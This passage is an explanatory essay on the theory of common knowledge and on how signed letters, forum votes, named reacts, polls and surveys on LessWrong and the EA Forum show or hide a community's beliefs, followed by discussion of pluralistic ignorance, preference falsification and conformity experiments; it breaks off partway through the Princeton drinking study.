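# Public endorsement statements and common knowledge: what signatures, reactions and polls reveal about a community's beliefs

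## What common knowledge is and why a public statement can create it

An endorsement statement is a fixed text that people publicly agree with, either by name or anonymously after someone has checked their identity. The best-known kinds are open letters and joint declarations by scientists. Polls and the labelled reactions under forum posts serve a similar purpose on a smaller scale. Readers of such a statement learn what its signers think about a subject, and they also learn that other readers now know it too. Since the late 1960s, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have developed a theory of this second effect, based on the idea of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

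Suppose 200 of a professional association's 300 members privately think that their field's standard safety test is worthless, and each has said so only to three trusted colleagues. A member who has heard the complaint from four people can't tell whether they are the only critics or a small sample of them. She also has some reason to discount what she heard, because people tend to confide in those who already agree. The association's newsletter then prints the sentence "The standard test does not work" with 200 names underneath. Every reader now knows how many colleagues reject the test, and knows that the other readers have the same list in front of them, even though hardly anyone has learned anything about the test itself.

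### Definitions

A private belief is one that a person holds whether or not anyone else knows about it. A fact is mutual knowledge when every member of a group knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each may think that she alone knows. Then one student says out loud that the instructor will be late again. This makes the fact common knowledge, even though every student already knew it.

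Let p be a proposition, such as "at least 150 members reject the test", and let E(p) mean that everyone in the group knows p. Mutual knowledge of p is E(p). The next level is E(E(p)): everyone knows that everyone knows p. Common knowledge, C(p), is the whole unending list at once:

C(p) = E(p) and E(E(p)) and E(E(E(p))) and …

Each level of knowledge implies the ones below it, because nobody can know something false. But a group can reach one level without reaching the next.

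The philosopher David Lewis introduced the term in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people settle on conventions such as the meanings of words. The sociologist Morris Friedell published a mathematical treatment the same year, and the economist Robert Aumann gave another in 1976, which he used to prove a theorem about disagreement. Aumann's definition avoids the endless list by counting a fact as common knowledge if an event has occurred that implies the fact and that everyone in the group must know about when it occurs. Lewis also started from something finite, a state of affairs that gives everyone reason to believe that it holds, that everyone else believes it holds, and that the fact in question is true. Scholars still argue over whether the two accounts are compatible. In the newsletter example, the printed page that all the members receive is the candidate for both Aumann's event and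 Lewis's state of affairs.

Lewis later called his term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what it describes need not be knowledge, or even true. The newsletter can make it common knowledge that these 200 people signed, but that doesn't show that the test works, since a mistaken belief can become just as public as a correct one.

In everyday English, "common knowledge" means only that everybody knows something. Koessler (2000) notes in *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors* that theorists call this mutual knowledge. Posts on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI risk, often use "mutual knowledge" where a theorist would write "common knowledge".

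### The muddy children

The standard demonstration that the higher levels can matter in practice is a puzzle that was already well known when the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a version of it in 1953.

Three children, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark, come in from the garden. Cathy and Jennifer have mud on their foreheads and Mark does not. Each child can see the other two faces but not their own, and they may not talk. Their father announces, "At least one of you is muddy." Then he repeatedly asks anyone who knows they are muddy to step forward. The children reason perfectly, and each assumes that the others do too.

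Before the father announced that at least one child was muddy, every child already knew it. Cathy could see Jennifer's mud, Jennifer could see Cathy's, and Mark, who was clean, could see both. If we call the announced fact p, then E(p), "everyone knows p", was already true, but E(E(p)), "everyone knows that everyone knows p", was not. Cathy did not know whether she was muddy herself. If she were clean, Jennifer would see two clean faces and could not rule out that nobody was muddy. So Cathy did not know that Jennifer knew p. After the announcement she did, because she heard it and saw Jennifer hear it.

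Nobody steps forward in the first round. A lone muddy child would have seen two clean faces, remembered the announcement and stepped forward at once, so all three children can now work out that at least two of them are muddy.

In round two, Cathy sees only one muddy face, Jennifer's. She knows there are at least two, so the other must be her own. Jennifer reasons the same way about Cathy, and both step forward together. Mark sees two muddy faces, so he can't tell whether his own is muddy until they step forward. Then he knows he is clean, because if he were muddy too, Cathy and Jennifer would each have seen two muddy faces and needed a third round.

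| Child | What the child sees | Who may be muddy, after the announcement | Who may be muddy, after the silence in round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cathy | Jennifer muddy, Mark clean | Jennifer alone, or Cathy and Jennifer | Cathy and Jennifer | Steps forward |
| Jennifer | Cathy muddy, Mark clean | Cathy alone, or Cathy and Jennifer | Cathy and Jennifer | Steps forward |
| Mark | Cathy and Jennifer muddy | Cathy and Jennifer, or all three | Cathy and Jennifer, or all three | Stays, then learns that he is clean |

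Suppose instead that the father asks the question without making the announcement. Nobody moves in round one, but the children learn nothing from this, since even a lone muddy child would have stayed where she was. Every later round therefore starts from the same position as the first. The same happens if he whispers the announcement to each child privately. Cathy doesn't know what Jennifer has heard, so she can't conclude anything from Jennifer standing still. The 200 members who had each told three colleagues were in roughly this position.

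If k children are muddy, they step forward in round k. Before the father's announcement, the group has k − 1 levels of "everyone knows" that somebody is muddy, but lacks the k-th. With ten muddy children, the group already has nine levels, and the announcement still changes what they do. Real children would lose track of the reasoning long before that, but the puzzle shows that the levels are logically different and that behaviour can depend on the difference.

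### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that exchanging private messages can fail to create common knowledge, however long it goes on. Members who dislike publicity therefore can't rely on telling a colleague, having her confirm, confirming her confirmation, and so on.

His game has two players, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* calls Lizzi and Joanna. There is a 49 percent chance that conditions are good for a joint venture, and only Lizzi learns whether they are. If they are good, her computer automatically e-mails Joanna's, which automatically confirms. Lizzi's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance ε of being lost, and the first loss ends the exchange. Each woman then sees how many messages her own computer has sent and must decide alone whether to go ahead.

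In Rubinstein's original version, the players play one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. Simpler payoffs lead to the same chain of reasoning. If both players go ahead in good conditions, each gets 1. A player who goes ahead alone, or in bad conditions, loses 2, and a player who stays out gets 0. So a player who thinks the other will more likely than not stay out should stay out too. Let ε be 1 percent.

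1. Lizzi's screen shows 0. Conditions are bad, and she stays out.
2. Joanna's screen shows 0. Either conditions are bad (probability 0.51) or they are good and the first message vanished (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). She is 99 percent sure that they are bad, and she stays out.
3. Lizzi's screen shows 1. She knows that conditions are good, but no confirmation has come. Either her message vanished, with probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation vanished, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, at 1/(2 − ε), or about 50.3 percent. In that case Joanna's screen shows 0 and Joanna stays out. So Lizzi stays out.
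4. Joanna's screen shows 1. She too knows that conditions are good. But it is slightly more likely that her own confirmation vanished than that Lizzi's answer to it did, and if it vanished Lizzi's screen shows 1, and Lizzi stays out. So Joanna stays out.

The same argument applies at 2, 3 and every higher number. When conditions are good and one message in a hundred is lost, the machines send a hundred messages on average before the exchange stops. Both women then know that conditions are good, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, yet neither goes ahead. If the good conditions had been common knowledge, going ahead together would have been a stable outcome.

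Rubinstein offered this as a paradox, and it is hard to believe that a real person looking at fifty confirmations would stay at home. But the argument still shows how the problem spreads. One case at the edge, where a player has good reason to stay out, makes the neighbouring case risky, and that makes the next one risky. In *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, coordination also fails for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. This fairly describes an association whose members share opinions at separate lunch tables.

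### Common p-belief

No real group can be certain at every level, because newsletters get lost in the post and people skip pages. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, therefore replaced knowledge with belief of at least a given probability, p. This p is unrelated to the proposition p in the definitions above, so let X be the fact in question. Let B(X) mean that everyone gives X a probability of at least p. Then X is "common p-belief" if B(X), B(B(X)), B(B(B(X))) and so on all hold. When p = 1, common p-belief is the same as common knowledge, apart from technicalities.

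It looks as if one would still have to check infinitely many levels. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, sets out the shortcut, which goes back to Monderer and Samet. It is enough to find an event F that has occurred and that meets two conditions:

- whenever F occurs, everyone gives F itself a probability of at least p;
- whenever F occurs, everyone gives X a probability of at least p.

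Suppose Ann and Ben are members of the association, and each, on opening the newsletter, is 90 percent sure that the other has opened it too. Let F be the event that both have opened it. When F occurs, each gives it a probability of 0.9, which satisfies the first condition. Both also see the 200 names, which satisfies the second. Meeting these two conditions is enough to make it common 0.9-belief between them, at every level, that 200 colleagues signed.

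Private confirmations fail this test. In an example from Morris, they leave two players less able to rely on each other than if they had no information. The example uses the information structure of the e-mail game, in which a number drawn at random stands for the messages sent and each player can narrow it down only to two neighbouring values. The event "at least one message" can be as likely as one wants beforehand, say 99 percent. If neither player receives any information, the event is common 0.99-belief, because both rely on those odds. Once each player sees her own message count, the event is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because each player always finds the lower of her two numbers a little more likely.

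The one-half threshold matters because someone willing to act on a 40 percent chance that the other player will join her can go ahead in the e-mail game as soon as her screen shows 1, and the unravelling never starts. So how much private communication hinders coordination depends on how much assurance people want before they act.

Common knowledge is harder to establish in a large group than in two-person examples. If each of 300 members has an independent 95 percent chance of opening the newsletter, the chance that all of them open it is about one in five million, so nobody could be confident that everyone has seen the names. A more modest claim would cover only the people who actually read the page, or say only that most members have read it. A statement can realistically create common belief of a high grade among its readers, but probably not across a whole profession.

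### Seeing others see

For the shortcut to apply, people must notice the event F and see each other noticing it. Chwe (2001) defines publicity this way in *Rational Ritual*, a book about ceremonies, advertising and protest. He argues that a royal procession is effective because each onlooker sees that everyone else is looking too.

His basic example is a crowded bus. Two co-workers have become separated when an acquaintance shouts from the pavement that they should both come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If one sees the other look up but cannot tell whether the other has seen her, she knows that both heard the shout, but she stays on. If their eyes meet, each knows that the other heard, each knows that the other knows this, and so on, and they get off.

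In Chwe's other cases, the message stays the same and only what its recipients know about each other changes. During the 1996 Republican primary, a contractor for Bob Dole's campaign telephoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying that they matched the campaign's television commercials. Chwe replies that the two differ even if the wording is the same, because a voter who got a call had little idea whether anyone else had, whereas a viewer of a commercial knows that others are watching it. E-mail offers the same choice, since a regular copy (cc) shows all the recipients and a blind copy (bcc) hides them.

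Another of his cases resembles the association before its newsletter. A man named George told his friends one at a time that he was gay, and asked the first of them not to discuss it until he had told the rest. For a while all the friends knew, but each was still keeping it secret. It stopped being a secret when they began to talk to each other.

Governments have also used the distinction. In 1977 Egypt tried to raise the price of bread, which had been fixed for years, and major riots followed. The government then made the loaves gradually smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaves had changed, but they could not tell how many others had noticed.

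A petition that organisers hand to a committee in a sealed envelope is in this sense a blind copy, even if it carries the same 200 names as the page in the newsletter. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) contrasts calling a group together, so that its members declare their willingness face to face, with informing them separately and relying on the links between them to spread the rest of the knowledge. The second method falls between a public statement and a blind copy. It does not establish some of the higher levels of knowledge about what others know, but it may be good enough in a small, close-knit group.

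An old objection to the idea of common knowledge is that nobody thinks "I know that she knows that I know" more than two or three steps deep. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people need to. Sixty online participants read short stories in which Edward and Sally both learn of an event such as a car crash. In the public version, they are standing together when it happens. In the asymmetrical version, Sally hears about it from a roommate, who adds that Edward saw it, and Edward doesn't know that she knows. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how sure they were that Edward held various beliefs about Sally's beliefs. In the public version, the average rating was 87.7 for the event itself and still 72.5 for a belief with six layers.

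The researchers then showed participants a sentence with eighteen layers, too many for anyone to follow, and asked whether such a belief would be justified. In the public version, 63.3 percent said yes, compared with 23.3 percent in the asymmetrical one. The gap was wider in a second study, which showed 57 participants cartoons of two security guards who see a coffee spill. In that study, 89.5 percent said yes when the guards could see each other, compared with 17.5 percent when each watched from behind a bookshelf.

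So people seem to infer any depth of "she knows that I know" directly from a public event, without working through each level. The samples are small, and judging what two fictional characters may believe is different from risking something on that judgment. De Freitas and his co-authors cite earlier experiments that come closer to testing how people act. Participants imagined themselves as hunters who could go after large game together or small game alone, and they chose the joint hunt more often after a public smoke signal than after a series of one-way messages. Some people, like the 17.5 percent, also see common knowledge where there is none. A member who assumes that everybody already knows what the profession thinks of the test will see little use in a list of names.

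People read online statements at different times, which the classical theory handles badly. A result from computer science implies that common knowledge in the strict sense can arise only if everyone acquires it at the same instant. By that standard, not even a video call creates common knowledge, because the sound reaches the participants with slightly different delays. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) propose tying each person's knowledge to an event in that person's own life instead of a shared clock time. The sender, as she sends the message, knows that the receiver, as he receives it, will know that the sender knew, and so on. Common knowledge then requires guaranteed arrival rather than simultaneity. A letter sent by carrier pigeon can create it even if the flight takes seven or eight hours, provided that pigeons always arrive. The messages in the e-mail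 game still cannot, because any of them may be lost. By the same reasoning, a pinned post that every member is bound to open eventually can create common knowledge over a week, but a mailing that may end up in a spam folder cannot, at least not in the strict sense.

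## What signatures, reactions and polls each make visible

The association's newsletter printed names under a fixed sentence and reached every member. Real communities tend to use tools that do only some of this. A vote on a forum comment counts people without naming them. A survey also reaches people who would have refused to sign. Some polls show their results only when a person clicks a button, so someone who has seen the results can't tell who else has.

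Even a tally that everyone can see may not reveal what people believe. Two hundred signatures under "The standard test does not work" show what the signers think of the test, but upvotes on an essay about the test don't show what the voters think of it, because people upvote essays for being clear, funny or new. The vote count is common knowledge among the essay's readers, but they may disagree about what it is evidence of.

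### Signed letters

A signer supplies a name, often with a job title, and accepts wording someone else chose. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Statement of Support for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the podcast host Liron Shapira (2025) praises the 2023 statement for documenting how widely academics and industry leaders agreed, but adds that not everyone who signed agreed passionately. The list can't show how strongly each signer agreed, since a signer who thinks extinction is nearly certain looks the same as one who puts it at 2 percent.

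A letter also gives people no way to record disagreement. A missing name may belong to an opponent, someone who agrees but dislikes the wording, someone who fears her employer, or someone nobody asked. Unless the organisers publish how many people could have signed, readers can't tell how many didn't.

Whether readers know that others have seen the letter depends on where it appears. They know this when it leads the news or hangs in the group's main meeting place, but if people reach it through private links to a website, each reader may suppose that few others have found it.

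### Upvotes and agreement votes

Posts and comments on LessWrong have a karma score, which is their upvotes minus their downvotes. Votes are anonymous, and users can cast strong votes that count for more than ordinary ones, so readers can't tell from the total how many people voted. A comment that forty people like and forty dislike can have about the same score as one that nobody noticed. The score also influences which comments readers see first.

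Until 2022, users had to express both quality and agreement with this single vote. *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree* (2019), by Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the site, describes the problem. He was often torn between upvoting a comment to encourage its author to write more like it and downvoting it because its argument was flawed and might mislead others. He thought many users upvoted only what they agreed with. This favoured arguments for conclusions readers already held, though he thought the most valuable comments were likely to be rigorous arguments for unpopular positions. He considered adding a second vote, for agreement, which would appear on the comment but not affect karma or sorting. He thought the idea would probably prove too complicated, as he said 90 percent of feature ideas do.

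The team tried a new voting system in *Open Thread—Jan 2022*, then added agreement votes to all new comment threads on 24 June 2022. A reader who finds a comment well argued but wrong can now upvote it and vote "disagree". Some early users found the pairs of scores hard to interpret. If a comment had +8 karma and −9 agreement, they couldn't tell whether the same people had cast both kinds of vote. Others doubted that people would use the agreement vote to judge whether a comment was true rather than to support their side. A comment that makes several claims also still gets only one agreement score.

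The AI researcher Alex Turner points out in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* that a reader sees the author's name, the karma and the agreement score, in that order, before the text. He objects that this sways people before they have formed a view, and he would move most of this information to the bottom of the comment. Habryka replied that he reads perhaps a tenth of what he scrolls past and needs the score to choose what to read. The LessWrong team also wants to keep the two scores next to each other to show users that the site treats approval and agreement as different things. This matters for common knowledge because an agreement score can reveal a shared opinion only if readers know what the vote means and expect other readers to know it as well.

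### Why the front page does not show what a community believes

Votes help decide the order of posts on LessWrong's front page. When LessWrong introduced agreement votes in 2022, they applied only to comments, so the front page had no separate score showing whether voters agreed with a post. A high position meant that voters wanted to see more posts of that kind.

Shapira ran into this problem in 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that artificial superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Shapira believed that many and perhaps most LessWrong users agreed. But on the front page he found a discussion of various aspects of the book, including well-written criticisms, disagreements and nitpicks. An outsider could easily have come away with the wrong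 impression of how the community had received the book.

This can happen without anyone voting insincerely. Suppose 800 of a forum's 1,000 voters agree with a book, and all votes count equally. One user posts a short note saying that the book is right. Fifty of the book's supporters upvote the note, but 30 other supporters downvote it because they learned nothing from it, and 20 opponents also downvote it, so its score is zero. A second user posts a careful criticism of one chapter. Ninety supporters upvote it because it taught them something, 40 opponents upvote it because they agree, and ten supporters downvote it, for a score of 120. The criticism goes to the top, even though more than two thirds of its upvotes came from people who agree with the book.

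Some users separate agreeing with a statement from upvoting the post that contains it. One commenter under Shapira's post clicked the agree react on his statement but declined to upvote the post, explaining that the front page should go to interesting arguments and good explanations, not to signals of what LessWrong thinks. Popularity can also attract criticism. Two commenters under Turner's post wrote that a high score makes them more inclined to look for a flaw. One expected more status for finding it, and the other wanted to correct an error that was misleading more people.

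A vote in early 2026 on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), had an even narrower meaning. In *Vote on our March debate week*, Toby Tremlett of the forum's team asked users to upvote the statements they would like to discuss, so a statement could win even if hardly anyone believed it.

A page full of supportive posts wouldn't be good evidence of what a community believes, since a few energetic authors could fill it. Readers would need to know how many people agree and how many don't, and a ranking of posts by interest doesn't show either number.

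### Reacts with names

A react is a small labelled icon that a reader attaches to a comment. Raymond Arnold, one of LessWrong's developers, argued for them in *FB/Discord Style Reacts* (2019). Because votes were anonymous, a user who wanted to let someone know she had read their reply had to write a comment, which took effort and cluttered the page. Arnold suggested keeping votes anonymous but showing who left a react when a reader hovers over it.

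He had mixed feelings about the names. Liking each other's comments in public is one way people form alliances, and he was wary of building that into the site. But when people work on a complicated idea together, it helps to know who has understood which part. He learned more from seeing that someone whose judgment he trusted agreed, or that several such people disagreed, than from seeing that a stranger agreed.

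Arnold also saw that a label works only if its meaning is shared. Everyone knows what Facebook's "haha" and "love" mean, and everyone knows that everyone else knows. "Oversimplified" is less clear. He wanted it to mean that a comment probably contained a subtle error, but a reader might take it as a complaint about style.

*Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts* describes how LessWrong tested reacts on some discussions, then on half of new posts, before turning them on by default for all new posts. The site also introduced inline reacts, which attach to a chosen piece of text. If a comment makes three claims, a reader can use inline reacts to agree with one and dispute another.

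*LessWrong reacts* lists the palette, which has more than fifty labels in 2026. According to its explanation, "Agreed" exists alongside the agreement vote because people could not otherwise know who agreed. "Unsure" lets readers show that they have no opinion, and another label lets them accept a text's explicit meaning but not its subtext. Someone signing a letter has neither option. "I Saw This" resembles the moment on Chwe's bus when the co-workers' eyes meet, except that the person who clicks doesn't learn who notices.

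On the EA Forum, by contrast, "agree" and "disagree" reactions were anonymous and the other reactions showed names, according to its *Forum update 10 new features* (2023).

On LessWrong, the names behind a reaction appear only when a reader hovers over the icon, so they are less public than the icon. Suppose Ann and Ben have both looked at the names, but each thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the other has. The list is then common 0.2-belief between them, well below the one half that mattered in the e-mail game. Writing the names in a comment would make them more public.

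Names can also make silence informative. One commenter under Arnold's post avoids using reacts on social media so that nobody can read anything into a missing one. Another replied that he had never seen people in chat groups interpret a missing react that way. Both can be right, because the effect depends on the size of the group. In a thread between five colleagues, four "Agreed" reacts draw attention to the fifth person, but among thousands of readers, nobody knows who saw the post.

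The palette also has nine probability reacts, for estimates of 1 percent or less, about 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75 and 90 percent, and 99 percent or more. They suit claims about risk, where "agree" can cover very different views. Shapira's statement called the book's thesis "likely, or at least all-too-plausibly right", and one reader replied that whether to agree depended on which probabilities this implied. Probability reacts distinguish a reader at 25 percent from one at 90 percent. The scale is coarse at the low end, though, so someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 4 percent chance has to choose between 1 and 10.

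### Comments as polls

By 2012, an earlier version of LessWrong let users insert polls into comments, as *Less Wrong Polls in Comments* explains, though they couldn't change the options after posting. Shapira looked for a poll feature in 2025 and found none. Another user told him he could ask people to use reacts instead, so he posted his statement as a separate comment and asked readers to click "agree" or "disagree" on it.

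Anyone can build a poll this way, with one comment for each claim. Unlike a letter, it shows opponents as well as supporters, and readers can argue about the wording underneath. But it includes only people who found the thread and chose to click. Since karma sorts the comments, a poll that many people answer but few upvote can end up far down the page. Shapira wondered whether anonymous or named answers would be better. The same comment can collect anonymous answers through the agreement vote and named ones through reacts, and the two results may differ.

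The LessWrong team introduced the site's latest editor in March 2026 in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. It lets authors embed small interactive programs in their posts, which could include questionnaires. Asking for reacts is much less work than making a questionnaire this way, which requires writing code and probably arranging to store everyone's answers.

### The EA Forum's debate slider

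The EA Forum built a tool to show where its users stand. For a week in July 2024, a banner on the site displayed the statement that the welfare of AI systems should be a priority for effective altruism. As Tremlett (2024) explains in *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week (July 1-7)*, users placed their icons, under their own names, anywhere on a line between disagreement and agreement, and could move them as often as they liked. They had to click "view results" to see the other icons, so they could make up their minds first if they preferred.

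The banner also recorded changes of mind. When a user moved her icon, the site prompted her to name which of the week's posts had influenced her, and it gave those posts points based on how far the icon had moved. The posts with the most points appeared at the top of a public list. A signed letter can only gain or lose names, so it doesn't record how far someone's view moved or what influenced it.

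A position on a line can still be ambiguous. A footnote defined "priority" as 5 percent of the movement's unrestricted funding and talent. One user pointed out that someone who firmly favoured 3 percent would have to go to the far left of the line and would look like an opponent of the whole cause. Tremlett suggested treating a half-agree as some figure below 5 percent, but the user answered that others might read it as accepting 5 percent with reservations. The user had proposed a line running from 0 to 100 percent of resources, which would have avoided the problem, but by then so many people had voted that Tremlett didn't want to change the question.

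The first version of the slider was anonymous. In a reply under *DIY debate week (April 28 – May 4th)* (2025), a member of the team explained why they added names. They expected people to be curious about the opinions of users they recognised, and to take their own vote more seriously if it was public. The team member thought this had broadly worked, but gave no figures. They also rejected an anonymous option, because people would choose it simply as the option that took the least effort. Anyone who needs privacy can open an anonymous account. The team wanted individuals to take public positions and cared less about measuring the preferences of the whole forum. The slider therefore shows the views of particular people more reliably than those of the average user, because people who don't want to vote under their names may not vote.

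Since April 2025, any user has been able to put such a poll in a post. Voters can add a comment, which is shown with a percentage for how strongly they agreed or disagreed. The forum's *Polls* page (2025) lists one from March 2026 that asks how convinced readers are that whiteleg shrimps are sentient. A poll inside a post reaches fewer people than a banner, which is shown to every visitor to the front page.

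### Community surveys

In a periodic survey, members of a community answer the same questions, usually in private, and the organisers publish the totals later. Respondents can disagree or say they don't know, and nobody has to defend an answer in front of colleagues. On LessWrong, even a firm opponent of Shapira's statement praised the site's surveys and said they took them every year.

Survey respondents also know only their own answers while the survey is open. After the organisers post the results, only people who read the post learn them, and these readers may be far fewer than the respondents. The organisers can report how many people responded, which is the right denominator for the survey's percentages, but often nobody knows the size of the community. If 1,500 people respond and 70 percent agree with a claim, readers learn of 1,050 supporters but still have to guess what people who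 didn't respond think.

### The instruments compared

The last column of the table applies only to people who have seen the display, because an unread page produces neither mutual nor common knowledge. "Common" in that column means a high degree of common belief, as it did for the newsletter.

| Instrument | What the participant supplies | What viewers see | Do viewers know that others see it? | Do disagreement and abstention show? | Common or only mutual knowledge? |
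|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed open letter | A name under a fixed text | The text and the names | Yes, if it appears where the group knows that everyone looks | Neither | Common in a prominent place, otherwise mutual at most |
| Anonymous upvote | A wish to see more or less of something | A net score | Yes, the score is next to the text | Dislike lowers the score; abstention doesn't show | Common for the score, but not for any belief |
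| Agreement vote | A yes or no to a comment | A net score without names | Yes, among readers of the thread | Disagreement lowers the score; abstention doesn't show | Common for the score, if readers agree on what the vote means |
| Named react | A label and a name | An icon, with names on hovering | Yes for the icon, hardly for the names | Disagreement and "Unsure" have their own labels; silence shows only in small groups | Common for the icon, usually only mutual for the names |
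| Probability react | A rough estimate and a name | Icons for the estimates, with names on hovering | As for the named react | Low estimates show; silence shows only in small groups | Common for the spread of estimates, usually only mutual for the names |
| Poll made from a comment | A vote or react on one claim | The claim and the responses to it | Yes, among readers of the thread | Disagreement shows; abstention doesn't | Common within the thread |
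| Debate slider | A named position on a line | All positions, after a click | They know that others see the banner, but not who has clicked | Disagreement shows; abstention doesn't | Common for the fact that a vote is on; for the result, only if people expect each other to click |
| Community survey | Private answers to many questions | Totals in a later report | Only if the report is prominent | Disagreement and "don't know" show; non-respondents don't | Common if the community follows the report, otherwise mutual at most |

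Organisers can bring survey or poll results closer to common knowledge without collecting new answers. If the EA Forum's team posts a picture of a poll's final slider at the top of the front page, readers no longer have to guess who clicked "view results". Reading a survey report aloud at the community's annual meeting reaches fewer people than posting it on a website, but everyone in the room can see who else is listening.

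## Why a group can be wrong about its own opinion

Survey results sometimes surprise the people who took the survey. Before they see the results, members estimate their group's opinion from what colleagues say and do, and this evidence can mislead all of them in the same direction. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not.

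In the usual illustration, a professor asks a lecture class whether there are any questions, and no one raises a hand. Each confused student knows she stayed quiet out of embarrassment, but she assumes the others stayed quiet because they understood.

The same thing can happen in the association where 200 of 300 members privately reject the standard test. If one critic in ten says so at the annual meeting, 20 people speak. A member who assumes that four in ten would speak up divides 20 by 0.4 and concludes that there are 50 critics. In general, if c people hold a view and a share s of them voice it, an observer who believes the share is t will estimate their number at c × s/t. She is wrong whenever t differs from s, and she can't easily check s because she would have to count the silent critics.

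If she also rejects the test but says nothing, her silence misleads the others. Suppose the estimate of 50 makes criticism look riskier, so only ten critics speak the following year. The same arithmetic then gives an estimate of 25 critics, half as many as before, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind about the test.

### Preference falsification

Some people go further and praise what they dislike. Suppose the association's chair asks for opinions, and 130 of the 180 quiet critics say the test is fine. With the 100 sincere supporters, 230 people then speak for the test and 20 against. If those critics had kept quiet, listeners would have heard 100 for and 20 against, and might have wondered what the rest thought.

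The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for choosing a public preference that differs from one's private preference. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition of a private preference as what a person would express without social pressure. Someone who says nothing is self-censoring rather than falsifying a preference.

Kuran developed the theory in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), in which people weigh three payoffs before they speak:

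- The intrinsic payoff depends on what the group ends up doing.
- The expressive payoff comes from speaking one's own mind.
- The reputational payoff comes from how others respond to what one says.

*Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (Rasmusen, 1996) illustrates this with a policy scale from 0 to 100. A person wants the group to choose 30 and would feel most honest saying so, but society rewards people who say 70. In a large group, her statement hardly affects the outcome, so her preference about what the group chooses has little influence on what she says.

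A simple formula shows how the other two payoffs trade off. Assume that both losses grow with the square of the distance from her preferred point, with weight e on expression and weight r on reputation. Her best public position is then

y = (30e + 70r) / (e + r).

If she cares equally about expressing her own opinion and protecting her reputation, she says 50. If reputation matters three times as much, she says 60, and anyone who takes that answer at face value will place her on the wrong side of the midpoint. How an answer affects her reputation depends on what others say, so she may change her public position when enough of them have changed theirs.

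Kuran (1987) shows in *Chameleon voters and public choice* that a policy few people want in private can win strong public support when people are rewarded or punished for the views they express. A secret vote prevents this, because nobody can reward or punish a vote they can't see. Under communist rule in Eastern Europe, some citizens joined in attacks on dissidents they privately admired, which made opposition look even more hopeless to everyone else. Similar pressure can also work against a government. Kuran (1990) points out in *Private and Public Preferences* that a person may join an anti-government riot only because staying on the sidelines seems dangerous. A signature can be insincere for the same reason, and some of those on the letter OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023 may have been.

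Rasmusen doubts the model's foundations. Many people feel no need to express themselves, and those who want to stand out might choose a position because nobody else holds it. A person who hopes to influence a decision may exaggerate her view instead of softening it. People also follow others because they trust their judgment, as when a group in a Korean restaurant lets one person pick the dishes. The others have learned from that person's choice and are not hiding a preference, but someone who hears only the order can't tell which happened.

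Researchers can sometimes detect falsification with a list experiment. Half of the respondents see a list of harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60 percent of respondents accept the sensitive statement, though nobody has admitted it individually. If only 35 percent accept it when asked directly, the difference suggests that some are hiding their view. The method needs large samples and can't identify which respondents are hiding their view.

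### Asch's lines

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would give an answer they could see was wrong in order to agree with a group. A participant sat among several others and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. People who judged the lines alone almost never got it wrong. But the others in the room were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn.

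Rasmusen reports that 32 percent of the participants copied the wrong answer. In Asch's first full experiment, participants copied the wrong answer in 32 percent of their responses in the misleading rounds. About a quarter of them never gave in, while some gave in almost every time.

Asch also let participants write their answers privately after hearing the others speak, and errors fell by about two thirds. Most people who had repeated the majority's answer aloud therefore seem to have known it was wrong. The remaining errors suggest that some participants had begun to doubt what they saw, so hearing others first may affect even a private answer. The EA Forum's slider offers some protection against this by hiding other users' positions until the user clicks.

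When one other member of the group gave the correct answer, participants followed the majority only about a quarter as often as they did when the rest of the group was unanimous. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer also reduced conformity, so part of the effect came from breaking the unanimity.

Asch's participants had little at stake, since they didn't have to work with the people in the room afterwards. They could also see the right answer. When a profession argues about a future risk, following the majority may be a reasonable way to learn, which makes conformity harder to recognise.

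### Drinking at Princeton

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published the best-known measurement of pluralistic ignorance in 1993. They asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds classic experiments to test AI systems as stand-ins for human participants, and its appendix describes three of Prentice and Miller's four studies.

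In the first study, 132 students answered on an 11-point scale. On average, they rated their own comfort at about 5.3 and the average student's at about 7.1. The gap appeared again in the second study, which had 242 participants, added a question about friends, and varied whether students rated themselves or others first.

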